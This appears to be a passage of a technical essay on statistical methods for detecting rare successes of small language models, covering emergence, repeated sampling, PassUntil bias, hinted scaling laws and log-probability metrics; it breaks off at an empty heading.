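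### Errors that are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that token errors are not independent, and in their appendix they call a constant error probability "empirically false". They keep both assumptions because the resulting curves look like the published ones. But the assumptions matter when planning a test, because they determine how many items are needed to test a small model.

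Errors tend to concentrate on hard items, which makes a weak model's nonzero accuracy easier to detect. Suppose a model always answers 1% of the items correctly and gets each token of the other answers right 19% of the time. Its average token probability is still about 0.2, but its accuracy is just over 1%, more than thirty times the 0.032% that q^L predicts. About 300 items would then give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, instead of 9,400.

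Addition seems to work somewhat like this. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), some models made independent mistakes at "close carries", roughly the places where the digits only just produce a carry or only just fail to. Their chance of a fully correct answer fit (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a mistake at one close carry and n is the number of close carries. This formula has the same form as q^L but a different exponent, so a long sum with no close carries would be easy.

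*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) explains why some carries are harder. A model that writes its answer from left to right must produce the first digit before it has worked out the later ones. The tested models, Mistral and Gemma, usually succeeded when the next column alone determined whether to carry. They tended to fail on sums such as 256 + 142, where the middle digits add to 9 and the carry depends on the units column. Bolton and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on multiplication fell as more columns produced a carry.

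Systematic errors have the opposite effect. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes additions in which the answer is longer than the numbers being added. When the software split numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, the model always got the first three digits of the answer right and the fourth wrong. If the answer has seven digits and the other six are right, 86% of the digits are correct, and q^L with one token per digit predicts 34% accuracy. The true accuracy is zero, so even a million more items of that kind would produce no correct answers.

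Tokens within an answer also vary in difficulty. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives the example of 592 × 392 = 232,064. Two Llama 2 models confidently wrote the correct first digit but got the last digit right in only about 20% of samples, although it follows from 2 × 2. If five independent tokens have probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.6 and their product is 3.2%, less than half of 0.6⁵. Raising the average token accuracy to the fifth power therefore overestimates the chance of a correct answer, while the average loss gives the right figure for a single item, because the sum of the tokens' log probabilities is the log of their product.

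The observed decline in accuracy with answer length is only weak support for independence. The sum of two four-digit numbers always has four or five digits, so the addition task offers only two lengths, and two points can't show whether the decline is geometric. Five-digit sums also always begin with 1, which makes their first digit very easy for the model to get right.

Evidence from outside arithmetic also supports the idea that small errors accumulate. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models. Those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that threshold. The paper examined accuracy on each intermediate step and suggested that errors adding up over the steps could explain the jump. Researchers have to determine for each task whether the exponent should be the number of tokens, carries or reasoning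 steps.

### What four model sizes can show

The 175-billion-parameter model is 26 times as large as the next largest in the experiment, and most of the rise in accuracy falls in that gap. Even with perfect measurements, the same four points would fit both a smooth increase and a sudden jump at 50 billion parameters. The original GPT-3 family had a 13-billion-parameter model in between, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not query it. Four models placed in random order would show steadily rising accuracy one time in 24, so a steady rise over four sizes is not strong evidence of a trend.

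A stricter check is to fit the formula to smaller models and use it to predict the largest model's score. The published multiplication scores are enough for a rough version of this check. Once L is fixed, the formula has two free constants, so the scores of Babbage (2.1%) and Curie (5.8%) determine the curve. It predicts 21% for DaVinci, which actually scored 19.8%.

This result is impressive only if the baseline is ignored. If 2 percentage points of every score come from items with a zero, the same calculation predicts 48%. Babbage's remaining 0.1 points are well within its standard error of 0.3, so the prediction could be almost anything. Testing Babbage on more items without zeros would establish how much skill it has and provide a real test of the predictive model. Schaeffer and colleagues report no such forecast, and Berti and colleagues criticise the claimed match for lacking error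 bounds and statistical tests.

In other model families, arithmetic scores do not always rise with size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* also lists results for six models from the open FairSeq family. On two-digit multiplication, the 125-million-parameter model scored 2.0% and the 355-million-parameter model only 0.4%. With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.1 points, that dip is not sampling noise. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% of nearly 17,000 multiplications right and the larger Qwen3.5-2B only 56.4%. More items would confirm both dips. Differences in how the models were trained or prompted could explain them, but such differences could also contribute to a smooth-looking rise over four sizes.

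### The reply that only exact answers matter

Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, objected in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people want exact answers on many tasks. In Wei's example, 37 is closer than −2.591 to the correct answer for 15 + 23, which is 38, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add. Wei accepts that a smoother substitute metric would be valuable if it could predict exact-match accuracy, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. On some tasks, such as transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss has a kink.

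This is a good objection to edit distance, but it hardly applies to the experiment with extra test items, which still used exact match and only measured it more finely. If a small model gets one sum in a thousand exactly right, it does give the answer Wei wants, though rarely.

Wei also reports that the curve keeps its shape when plotted on a logarithmic scale. However, that plot uses the error rate, because accuracy is often zero. This hides improvement at low accuracy. When accuracy rises from 0.032% to 1.0%, the error rate only falls from 99.97% to 98.98%. A logarithmic plot of accuracy would show the 32-fold gain, provided the test has enough items to measure it.

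Wei's stronger point is that even if accuracy would look smooth with enough model sizes, nobody could predict the later rise from the flat scores of models below the threshold. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University makes a similar criticism in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* She says that the study does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Extra test items can help with prediction if they reveal a measurable rise in the scores that looked flat. But the experiment explained jumps that were already known and did not forecast a new one.

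Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares exact match to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump improves gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar because one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can ruin the result. For addition, researchers know that the steps are digits and carries. For a new task, they may not know the steps until a model has solved it, so until then they would have no exponent to put into the formula. They can still count small models' exact successes, but they can't calculate in advance how many test items they will need.

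In a May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the researcher's choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the published version, they concluded only that this choice can explain them. They added that large language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three other model families with reported jumps, because those models were private. Later studies found jumps that remain under continuous scores, and more test items could not have smoothed these away.

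## Sampling many answers per item instead of adding items

There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply, and most tests have far fewer items. An evaluator who has run out of items can still sample more answers from the model for each one. When items are expensive to write, this is often the only affordable way to find out whether a model that scored zero has a small success rate.

### What extra rollouts do to the error

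Let P be the model's success probability on one particular item. P differs between items, and its average over the population is p. If a test has n items and the model answers each of them K times, Miller's split of the variance becomes

variance of the score = Var(P)/n + E[P(1 − P)]/(nK)

Var(P) is the variance between items, and E[P(1 − P)] is the average variance within an item, the only part that extra rollouts reduce.

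Suppose a model never solves 95% of the items in a population and solves each of the other 5% one time in five. Its accuracy is 1%, the variance between items is 0.0019, and the average variance within an item is 0.008. A typical test of 100 items contains 95 that the model never solves and 5 that it sometimes solves.

| Design | Answers | Standard error for the population (points) | Standard error if only these 100 items matter (points) |
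|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 rollout each | 100 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 100 items, 10 rollouts each | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 100 items, 1,000 rollouts each | 100,000 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 new items, 1 rollout each | 1,000 | 0.31 | – |

A thousand answers to new items estimate population accuracy better than a hundred thousand answers to the old ones. Nearly all the benefit of the extra rollouts comes from the first ten, because the remaining error depends on how many solvable items the test happens to include. An analyst who treated the 100,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.03 points for the population, which is about fourteen times too small.

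The last column applies when the goal is to measure performance on these particular items, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with published questions and important open problems. A capability curve is an intermediate case. All the models answer the same items, so many rollouts can establish quite precisely how success on those items grows with model size. The uncertainty about whether it grows the same way on other items still depends on the number of items.

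How much extra rollouts help also depends on how a model's successes are spread across items. If the model with 1% accuracy solved every item one time in a hundred, another answer to an old item would reduce the error as much as an answer to a new one. With successes spread this evenly, the 9,400 answers for the weakest of the five models in the arithmetic example, at 0.032% accuracy, could come from 94 rollouts on each of 100 items. If the model instead always solved one item in a hundred and never the others, extra rollouts would not reduce the error. A few rollouts per item are enough to distinguish these cases once there are some successes. With K rollouts per item and a share a of right answers on each item, the average of K/(K − 1) × a(1 − a) over the items is an unbiased estimate of the variance within items.

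With an estimate of both parts, an evaluator can calculate the cheapest design. If a new item costs c times as much as an answer, the best number of rollouts per item is

K = √( c × E[P(1 − P)] / Var(P) )

In the example, this gives about 20 answers per item if an item costs as much as 100 answers, and about 65 if it costs as much as 1,000. If items are free, one answer per item is best.

On real tests, differences between items often account for most of the variance. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 programming tasks. The agent solved 83 tasks in none of the runs and 10 in all of them, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. If the agent solves about one task in five, Nguyen's rough figure for a small model, the sampling error after eight runs is at most about 0.8 points, while the error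 from the choice of tasks is at least 2.7 points. A ninth run would therefore do little to improve a prediction of performance on new tasks.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly found that differences between items made up about 80% of the variance of the MMLU score, and changes to the prompt only 2.7%. The paper's procedure for a fixed budget uses all the available items before varying the prompt.

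Sampling more answers helps more when two models are compared on the same items, because much of the variance between items cancels while the randomness of the answers remains. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Wang found that the error from the choice of items was typically less than half the error from sampling answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, where averaging 36 answers per task would make it possible to detect differences a quarter as large. More answers per item can therefore help a lot in checking whether a dip between two neighbouring models is real, even where they would do little to improve the estimate of either model's accuracy on new items.

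### Average success and success in any of k tries

Repeated answers allow two different scores, and they can be far apart. The average success rate is the share of all answers that are right. The other score, called pass@k, is the share of items that the model solves at least once in k tries. As *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines it,

pass@k = average over items of 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

The model in the example above has a pass@10 of 4.5% and a pass@1,000 of 5%, because it can never solve the other 95% of items. A model that solves every item one time in a hundred has the same average success rate, but a pass@10 of 9.6% and a pass@1,000 of almost 100%. The growth of pass@k thus shows how successes are spread across items. *More Bang for the Buck* derives that if the density of items with success rate P is proportional to P^(α − 1) for P near zero, the share of items still unsolved falls in proportion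 to k^(−α) once k is large. With an α of 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many tries.

Even a second run can add to the number of problems a model solves. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Across both runs, it solved eight different problems (17%).

For a capability curve, the choice between pass@k and the average success rate should depend on how the model will be used. Pass@k measures the danger when someone can recognise a right answer and easily try again, as when breaking into a computer network, while the average success rate measures it when the model gets only one attempt. A developer who plots pass@100 for small models and single-run accuracy for the largest would make an ability seem to emerge earlier than it does and might hide a jump.

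### PassUntil

Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, a method for testing small models. The model answers the same item repeatedly until r answers pass, and the success probability is estimated as r/K, where K is the total number of answers. The researchers set r to 1 or 2. An easy item needs only a few answers, but a hard one can take up to the limit, which was 100,000 on most of their tests and 10,000 on HumanEval.

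They trained two series of models, one on program code and one on code mixed with ordinary text. Each series has seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with similar proportions and 20 tokens of training text per parameter. This is a much better basis for a capability curve than the four GPT-3 models. The training loss of the models fell along a smooth power law, and from this the researchers derived a law for the success probability,

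p = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. It has the same shape as the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log p) = log c − α log N, so a model series that follows the law forms a straight line when log(−log p) is plotted against log N.

The researchers fitted the law to the six smaller models and forecast the score of the largest. They did this both for the average over the whole test and item by item, because items improve at different speeds. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% for the next three. For items with too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers also used the loss on the correct answer.

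| Test and model series | Actual score, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast from test average | Forecast item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In Date Understanding, a model infers dates from a short description, and in Emoji Movie it names the film that a row of emojis represents. Hu and colleagues emphasise the first forecast, which missed by only 0.05% of the actual score. The closeness of that forecast is partly luck, because the miss of 0.003 points is much smaller than the score's likely sampling error. The other item-by-item forecasts were off by 2%, 3% and 19%. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, since the largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the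 next one and used about 2.5 times as much training compute.

More importantly, the flat part of the curve on these tests hid smooth improvement among the small models. Their success rates were as low as about one in 100,000 and rose steadily with size. No ordinary test of this length could have shown this. Even the largest model, answering each of the 41 Emoji Movie items once, would score zero about 90% of the time.

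The researchers also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern, such as an odd date format, from four examples. On three of these tasks, measured success stayed at zero for one or both of the two smallest models, even with up to 100,000 answers per item. Two million failures, 100,000 on each of 20 items, imply an average success rate below 0.00015% on those items, but they constrain the rate for the whole task much less. If a model always solved 10% of a task's possible items and never solved the rest, a random sample of 20 items would have a 12% chance of including none it could solve.

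### Growth that speeds up

The other five of the eight tasks gave measurable scores at every size, but their curves did not follow the law. When the researchers plotted log(−log p) against log N, the line bent downwards, which means each increase in size helped more than the one before. They call this accelerated emergence.

| Relative model size | Accuracy under the smooth law | Accuracy with accelerating growth |
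|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 14% | 5.0% |
| 64 | 37% | 37% |

Applying the smooth law to the first two accelerating scores, even if they were measured perfectly, would give a forecast of 3.4% for the largest model instead of 37%. Growth is gradual in both columns. Sampling more answers per item would make the early scores more precise, but it would not correct the forecast.

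Hu and colleagues prove two theorems about possible causes. The first concerns tasks with several steps, which many researchers had suggested as the source of sudden gains. It assumes that the model must get every step right and that each step's success probability follows the smooth law with its own constants. The probabilities multiply, so the values of −log p add up. The total falls quickly at first as the fast-improving steps get better, but later the slowest step dominates it. The line therefore either stays straight or bends upwards as growth slows. Under these assumptions, multi-step reasoning cannot cause accelerated emergence.

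In the second theorem, the network contains several circuits, which are groups of components that each carry out one way of solving the task. Each circuit follows the smooth law, and the model succeeds as often as its best circuit does. Small models rely on a circuit that works slightly better at first but improves slowly. Larger models switch to one that starts out worse but improves faster, so the line bends downwards. If this is right, even a perfect estimate of small models' success rate would give little sign of the second circuit, because nearly all their successes would come from the first.

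The evidence for circuits is weak. A curve with two circuits fitted the scores better than the smooth law did, but it has four free constants instead of two, and there are only seven model sizes. The researchers call their validation superficial and did not look for the circuits inside the models.

A simpler explanation is that the items differ in difficulty. Suppose 10% of the items are easy, 90% are hard, and every item follows the smooth law, with −log p halving each time model size quadruples. Over four such sizes, average accuracy can then go from 6% to 9%, 21% and 43%. The −log of this average falls by 16%, then 34%, then 45%. Its decline speeds up because accuracy on the hard items becomes substantial after accuracy on the easy ones is already near its maximum. Hu and colleagues fitted only test averages for these tasks because they reasoned that items written to test one skill might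 not vary much in difficulty. Fitting a curve to each item would check this directly, and the method already includes the repeated sampling needed to do so.

### The bias from stopping at a success

*A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) discussed sampling until a set number of successes as a way to count blood cells. A count of 1,000 cells estimates a common type at 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes require. It estimates a rare type at 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to rule out 2%. Someone who doesn't know the frequency in advance can't choose a suitable sample size, so they can instead count until they have found a fixed number of the rare cells.

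However, r/K is then a biased estimate. With r = 1, a model that happens to succeed on its first try gets an estimate of 100%, and on its second try 50%. Such early successes are rare but count for so much that they raise the average estimate. The expected value of 1/K is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

| True success probability | Average estimate, r = 1 | Average estimate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 16.5% |
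| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.20% |
| 0.001% | 0.012% | 0.002% |

At a success probability of 0.1%, the estimate is on average 6.9 times the true value with r = 1 and almost twice the true value with r = 2. This factor grows as the success probability falls, so the bias flattens the capability curve. With r = 1, a true hundredfold rise from 0.1% to 10% would look like a 37-fold rise.

A successful forecast does not rule out the bias. If every item had the same success probability, biased scores that follow the smooth law would still lie close to a straight line in the plot of log(−log p), though the line would be 10% to 20% too steep. The largest model's score would contain the same kind of error as the forecast. Because the biased scores would stay close to a straight line, the bias alone is unlikely to explain the downward bend of accelerated emergence.

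Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that a small correction removes the bias. For r of at least 2,

(r − 1) / (K − 1)

equals p on average. It is unbiased at r = 2 but very noisy. For p = 0.1%, its standard error is 2.4 times the value of p. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, gives a bound on the variance for r of at least 3, which makes the standard error relative to p at most about 1/√(r − 2). Twenty-seven successes bring it down to 20%. They take 27/p answers on average, or 27,000 at p = 0.1%.

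It is not clear how much this bias affects the published PassUntil scores. Hu and colleagues list twelve success rates for their two HumanEval examples, and all are multiples of 1/1,600. One is 35.06%, which stopping after one or two successes cannot produce, because the nearest possible rates are 33.3% and 40%. The listed rates appear to come from 1,600 answers per problem, and when the number of answers is fixed in advance, the share that are correct is an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

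A fixed number of answers per item is also better when the aim is to estimate an average over items. For example, if a model solves each of 100 items 0.1% of the time, stopping at two successes per item and using Haldane's correction takes about 200,000 answers in total and gives a standard error of 24% of the average. Spreading the same number of answers evenly across the items gives 7%. PassUntil collects fewer answers on the easy items, but these contribute most to the average, so their estimates need to be precise.

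An evaluator who doesn't know p beforehand can apply Haldane's rule to the whole test instead of each item. They draw an item at random, collect one answer, put the item back and repeat until 27 answers have passed in total. The corrected estimate is unbiased for the average pass rate across the test, with a standard error of at most about 20% of its value, however the successes are spread over the items.

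### Guesses and most likely answers

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options passes after four tries on average, so the method stops sampling far too early to detect a slight improvement. A fixed number of rollouts can do better, provided the model guesses independently each time. If a model knows 1% of 1,000 four-option items, 100 rollouts per item are enough to show clearly that its score is above chance, although this takes 100,000 answers instead of 21,000 on new items. If the model tends to pick the same option each time it sees an item, its lucky guesses recur across rollouts and don't average out.

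Lucky guesses can also be a problem in free-answer tests when success rates are this small. Emoji Movie counts an answer as right if the film's title appears anywhere in the model's output, and some titles are common words such as "it". Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 items for this reason, after finding that small and large models passed them about equally often. They also removed three date questions whose answers appeared in the text. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a few such items can account for nearly all the passes.

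Repeated sampling also measures a different quantity from many published curves, which score the answer a model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an item 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time. Picking the most likely answer then always fails. As models grow and the right answer overtakes the wrong one, the success rate under random sampling rises gradually, while the score for the most likely answer jumps from zero to one. If this happens on many items at about the same model size, the test score based on most likely answers will also jump, even if the curve from random sampling is smooth.

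Sampling settings also matter. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and turn variance within items into variance between them. In Miller's example with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between items. Wang observed such a shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons came from sampling answers, while at 0.2 most came from the choice of items, with the total about the same. Excluding unlikely tokens can also make a solvable item impossible if the right answer contains one of them. All models on a curve therefore need the same settings for their success rates to be comparable.

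### When "never solved" means "too few runs"

By the rule of three, a model that has failed an item 128 times may still have a success probability of up to 2.3% on it. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 hard mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. They then drew ten new batches of 128 answers per problem. In each batch, the model solved about 19.5% of the problems at least once, although its average success rate was only 0.23%. In the same paper, five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters were each given 50 new attempts at problems they had failed 100 times, and they solved between 11% and 18% of them.

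Some of these successes may be marking errors, because a language model judged the answers. If it wrongly accepted one in 500 wrong answers, those errors alone would make about 23% of the problems count as solved within 128 tries. Wrong reasoning can also lead to a right final answer, which makes the true share of solvable problems lower still.

Failure can also depend on the prompt. Labiad and colleagues trained a small model to suggest approaches to each problem, and with these suggestions Qwen2.5-32B solved 39% of the 1,000 problems in 128 tries each. More tries with the original prompt measure the model's success rate with that prompt only, and another prompt may give a higher rate.

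Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much more stable failures in *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, where they train models to give up early on problems they can't solve. They label a problem unsolvable if 16 rollouts all fail, and only 0.43% of these labels changed after eight more rollouts. This implies an average success rate of about 0.05% on the "unsolvable" problems. That rate is negligible for their purpose, but it matters when looking for weak abilities, because it is fifty times the rate of one in 100,000 that PassUntil can detect.

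On very hard problems, extra runs can eventually add little or nothing. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 research-level problems. The model solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, while the last 16 runs together added only 1.5. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

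Those thousand failures are good evidence that GPT-5 could not solve many more of the problems with a hundred further tries, but because only ten problems were sampled, up to a quarter of the problems in that group could still have been solvable. Epoch AI also points out that such a check could miss very small success rates. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs 709 tries for an even chance of solving the problem at least once. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, a later model, had ten extra runs on the hardest 48 problems and in one of them solved a problem that no model had solved before.

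Ruling out ever smaller success rates soon takes too much compute when each answer is a long piece of reasoning. Making the items easier can reduce the compute needed. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that one rollout per problem with a hint ranked very similar models as accurately as five rollouts without one.

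## Easier versions and continuous scores when successes are too rare to count

According to Van Adrichem and colleagues, one run on AISI's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000 when a frontier model uses its full allowance of 100 million tokens. If the model had a 0.1% chance of success per run, we would need 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing at least one success, and they would cost $9 million or more.

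Evaluators can instead measure a more frequent event, or a score that varies more finely than right or wrong, and infer the success rate from it. This inference always depends on an assumption about how the substitute measure relates to the original test. The best check is usually to try the method on stronger models or easier tasks, where successes are frequent enough to count.

### Showing the model part of the solution

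Van Adrichem and colleagues turn a test into a series of easier versions with the same problems but more and more help. The hint level H measures how much help a version gives, and H = 0 is the original test.

The researchers tried three kinds of hint. Truncation puts the opening of a worked solution in the prompt, so at H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30%. Masking blanks out random words in the solution, leaving 30% of them visible at H = 0.3. The researchers cut the final answer from these solutions so that models couldn't copy it. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher, which gets the full solution in its prompt. Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates next-token probabilities. At each step, the software adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the tested model and draws the next token from the combined scores.

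On GSM8K, where the Delphi models' plain accuracy stays near the floor until 10²² FLOPs, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7% with half the words of the solution visible. Accuracy rises smoothly with both compute and hint level, and one formula describes both:

accuracy = max( F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. A and L are the upper and lower limits of the curve, F is a floor for models that have not begun to improve, and the three βs are constants. Because the formula adds β₁C and β₂H, a given hint is equivalent to the same number of tenfold increases in compute for every model. This assumption makes it possible to forecast unhinted scores from hinted ones.

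An invented example with F = L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 6 shows how this works:

| Compute relative to the largest model | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.08% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 11% | 71% |
| 1/10 | 4.3% | 48% | 95% |
| 1 | 25% | 87% | 99% |

A full hint raises a model's score about as much as a thousandfold increase in compute here. Measuring the two smallest models takes thousands of items without hints, but a few hundred items with hints are enough to roughly forecast the largest model's 25% score without hints.

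In the real experiment, the 10²³-FLOP Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted law, fitted using logit mixing on models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of that compute, predicted this score to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' plain scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOPs.

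More rollouts would have done little to fix the ordinary curve. Each budget below the largest already had about 49,000 answers to 256 problems, and below 10²² FLOPs only 0.5% to 2% of those answers were right. The number of training seeds mattered more. With one trained model per budget instead of three, the hinted law's average error over nine choices of fitting data rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

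Over all model families and tests, which also included AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the median error was 4.3 points for hinted laws and 21 points for the ordinary curve. Part of this gap arises because an S-curve extrapolates poorly when fitted only to near-zero scores. The ordinary curve, fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted almost 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast, an average of the masking and truncation forecasts, missed by 3.0 points.

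On the Delphi models, masking alone underpredicted and truncation alone overpredicted, and such errors may not cancel on another test. The averaged forecast beat the ordinary one in 17 of 19 comparisons, but these cover only five combinations of model family and test. An error of 4.3 points is also large for a model that will score 12%.

### Which hints carry information

Some ways of making a test easier are useless for forecasting. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a procedure that gives the model the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets it try. If a is the plain accuracy, the hinted accuracy is H + (1 − H)a. Two models with a plain accuracy of zero therefore have the same hinted accuracy at every H, so the hints can't show which is closer to succeeding. The researchers prove that the same is true of any hint whose effect depends only on plain accuracy.

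An evaluator can check a new kind of hint by giving it to several models that all score about zero without it and seeing whether their hinted scores rise with size. If the scores don't rise, the hints cannot support a forecast. A stricter check is to fit the law without the largest model already trained and compare the forecast for that model with its actual score without hints.

Logit mixing failed the simple check on one family, Qwen2.5, where small models scored higher on AIME than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The small models' preferences among tokens were weaker, so the same H gave the teacher more influence over their answers. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely restored the expected order, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

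Hints also help only if the model can use them. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even with the whole solution in the prompt. Logit mixing gives weak models more help, but it requires a teacher model with the same tokenizer.

The main practical limit is that every problem needs a correct worked solution. Frontier models wrote the solutions for AIME and HLE, which works only for problems that such models can already solve. This is one reason the researchers used just 176 of HLE's 2,500 questions. A developer who wants early warning of an ability that no model has yet would need people to write the solutions.

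### Ranking models that all score near zero

Hints can also show which of several weak models is best. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models with accuracies from 0.06% to 0.81% on 60 AIME problems, and another seven with 1.7% to 3.0% on the HLE questions. To establish the true order, they collected 4,096 plain rollouts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on HLE. With only one plain rollout per problem, the AIME models would average between 0.04 and 0.5 right answers, so most would tie at zero.

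The researchers instead ran one rollout per problem with a truncated solution as a hint, spreading ten hint levels over the problems. They measured agreement with the true order of the seven models by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With one rollout per problem, hints raised τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on HLE. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a gain of 0.33 is equivalent to seven pairs going from tied to correctly ordered. Without hints, it took about five rollouts per problem on AIME and six on HLE to reach the same τ.

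A hinted ranking has little noise, but it can be wrong in a way that more hinted rollouts will not correct. With a larger budget, the method therefore uses the remaining rollouts on the original problems. The hinted score counts as much as eight of those rollouts, so its influence fades as the budget grows. The quality of the ranking also depends on how much of the solution the hint reveals. On AIME, the ranking was best at 70% and much worse at 100%, while on HLE it kept improving up to the full solution.

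It is doubtful that the models have a true order on HLE. The researchers also ranked them by pass@k, which on AIME gave the same order as average accuracy for every k up to 50. On HLE, agreement between the two rankings fell from a τ of 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50, which is no better than chance. Average accuracy on HLE also ranks Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter model (2.6%) above its 32-billion-parameter model (2.4%), a difference too large to be sampling noise on these questions. Scores this low may reflect guessing habits more than ability. Before using hints to recover a ranking, an evaluator should check that average accuracy and pass@k agree on it.

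### Scoring the probability of the right answer

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate a model's success probability on some items directly, instead of estimating it from thousands of rollouts. This works when the model writes a short answer without reasoning first and only one wording counts as correct. The model's success probability on the item is then the probability of that wording.

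Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01% on a typical item and another gives it 0.1%. Telling them apart by counting successes takes about 10,600 items per model. Their log probabilities differ by 2.3 on average, and if this difference has a standard deviation of 2 across items, the formula for same-items comparisons gives six items. Fewer items are needed because log probabilities measure how close a model came to the right answer, while failures give almost no information about this.

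For longer answers, the usual measure is bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a reference text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower values are better. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens.

*Signal and Noise* compared this measure with ordinary scores on 30 tests. Its "signal" is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Its "noise" is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved near the end of one training run), divided by their average. The researchers also recorded how often 150-million-parameter models ranked pairs of training datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models did, where guessing would give 50%, and they forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter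 model from much smaller ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the ordinary score and the second is for bits per byte.

| Test | Signal divided by noise | Dataset pairs in the same order | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 39% → 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 12% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 24% → 1.0% |
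| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 19% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 28% |

The gains are largest on mathematics and programming, where small models hardly ever succeed. With bits per byte, forecasts improved on 73% of the 30 tests but became worse on Jeopardy and SQuAD, where accuracy already had a strong signal. The formula behind the figures for dataset pairs uses the same measure for the small and the large models, so the 90% on Minerva MATH means that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. It doesn't show how well they predict the large models' accuracy.

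### When answer probabilities mislead

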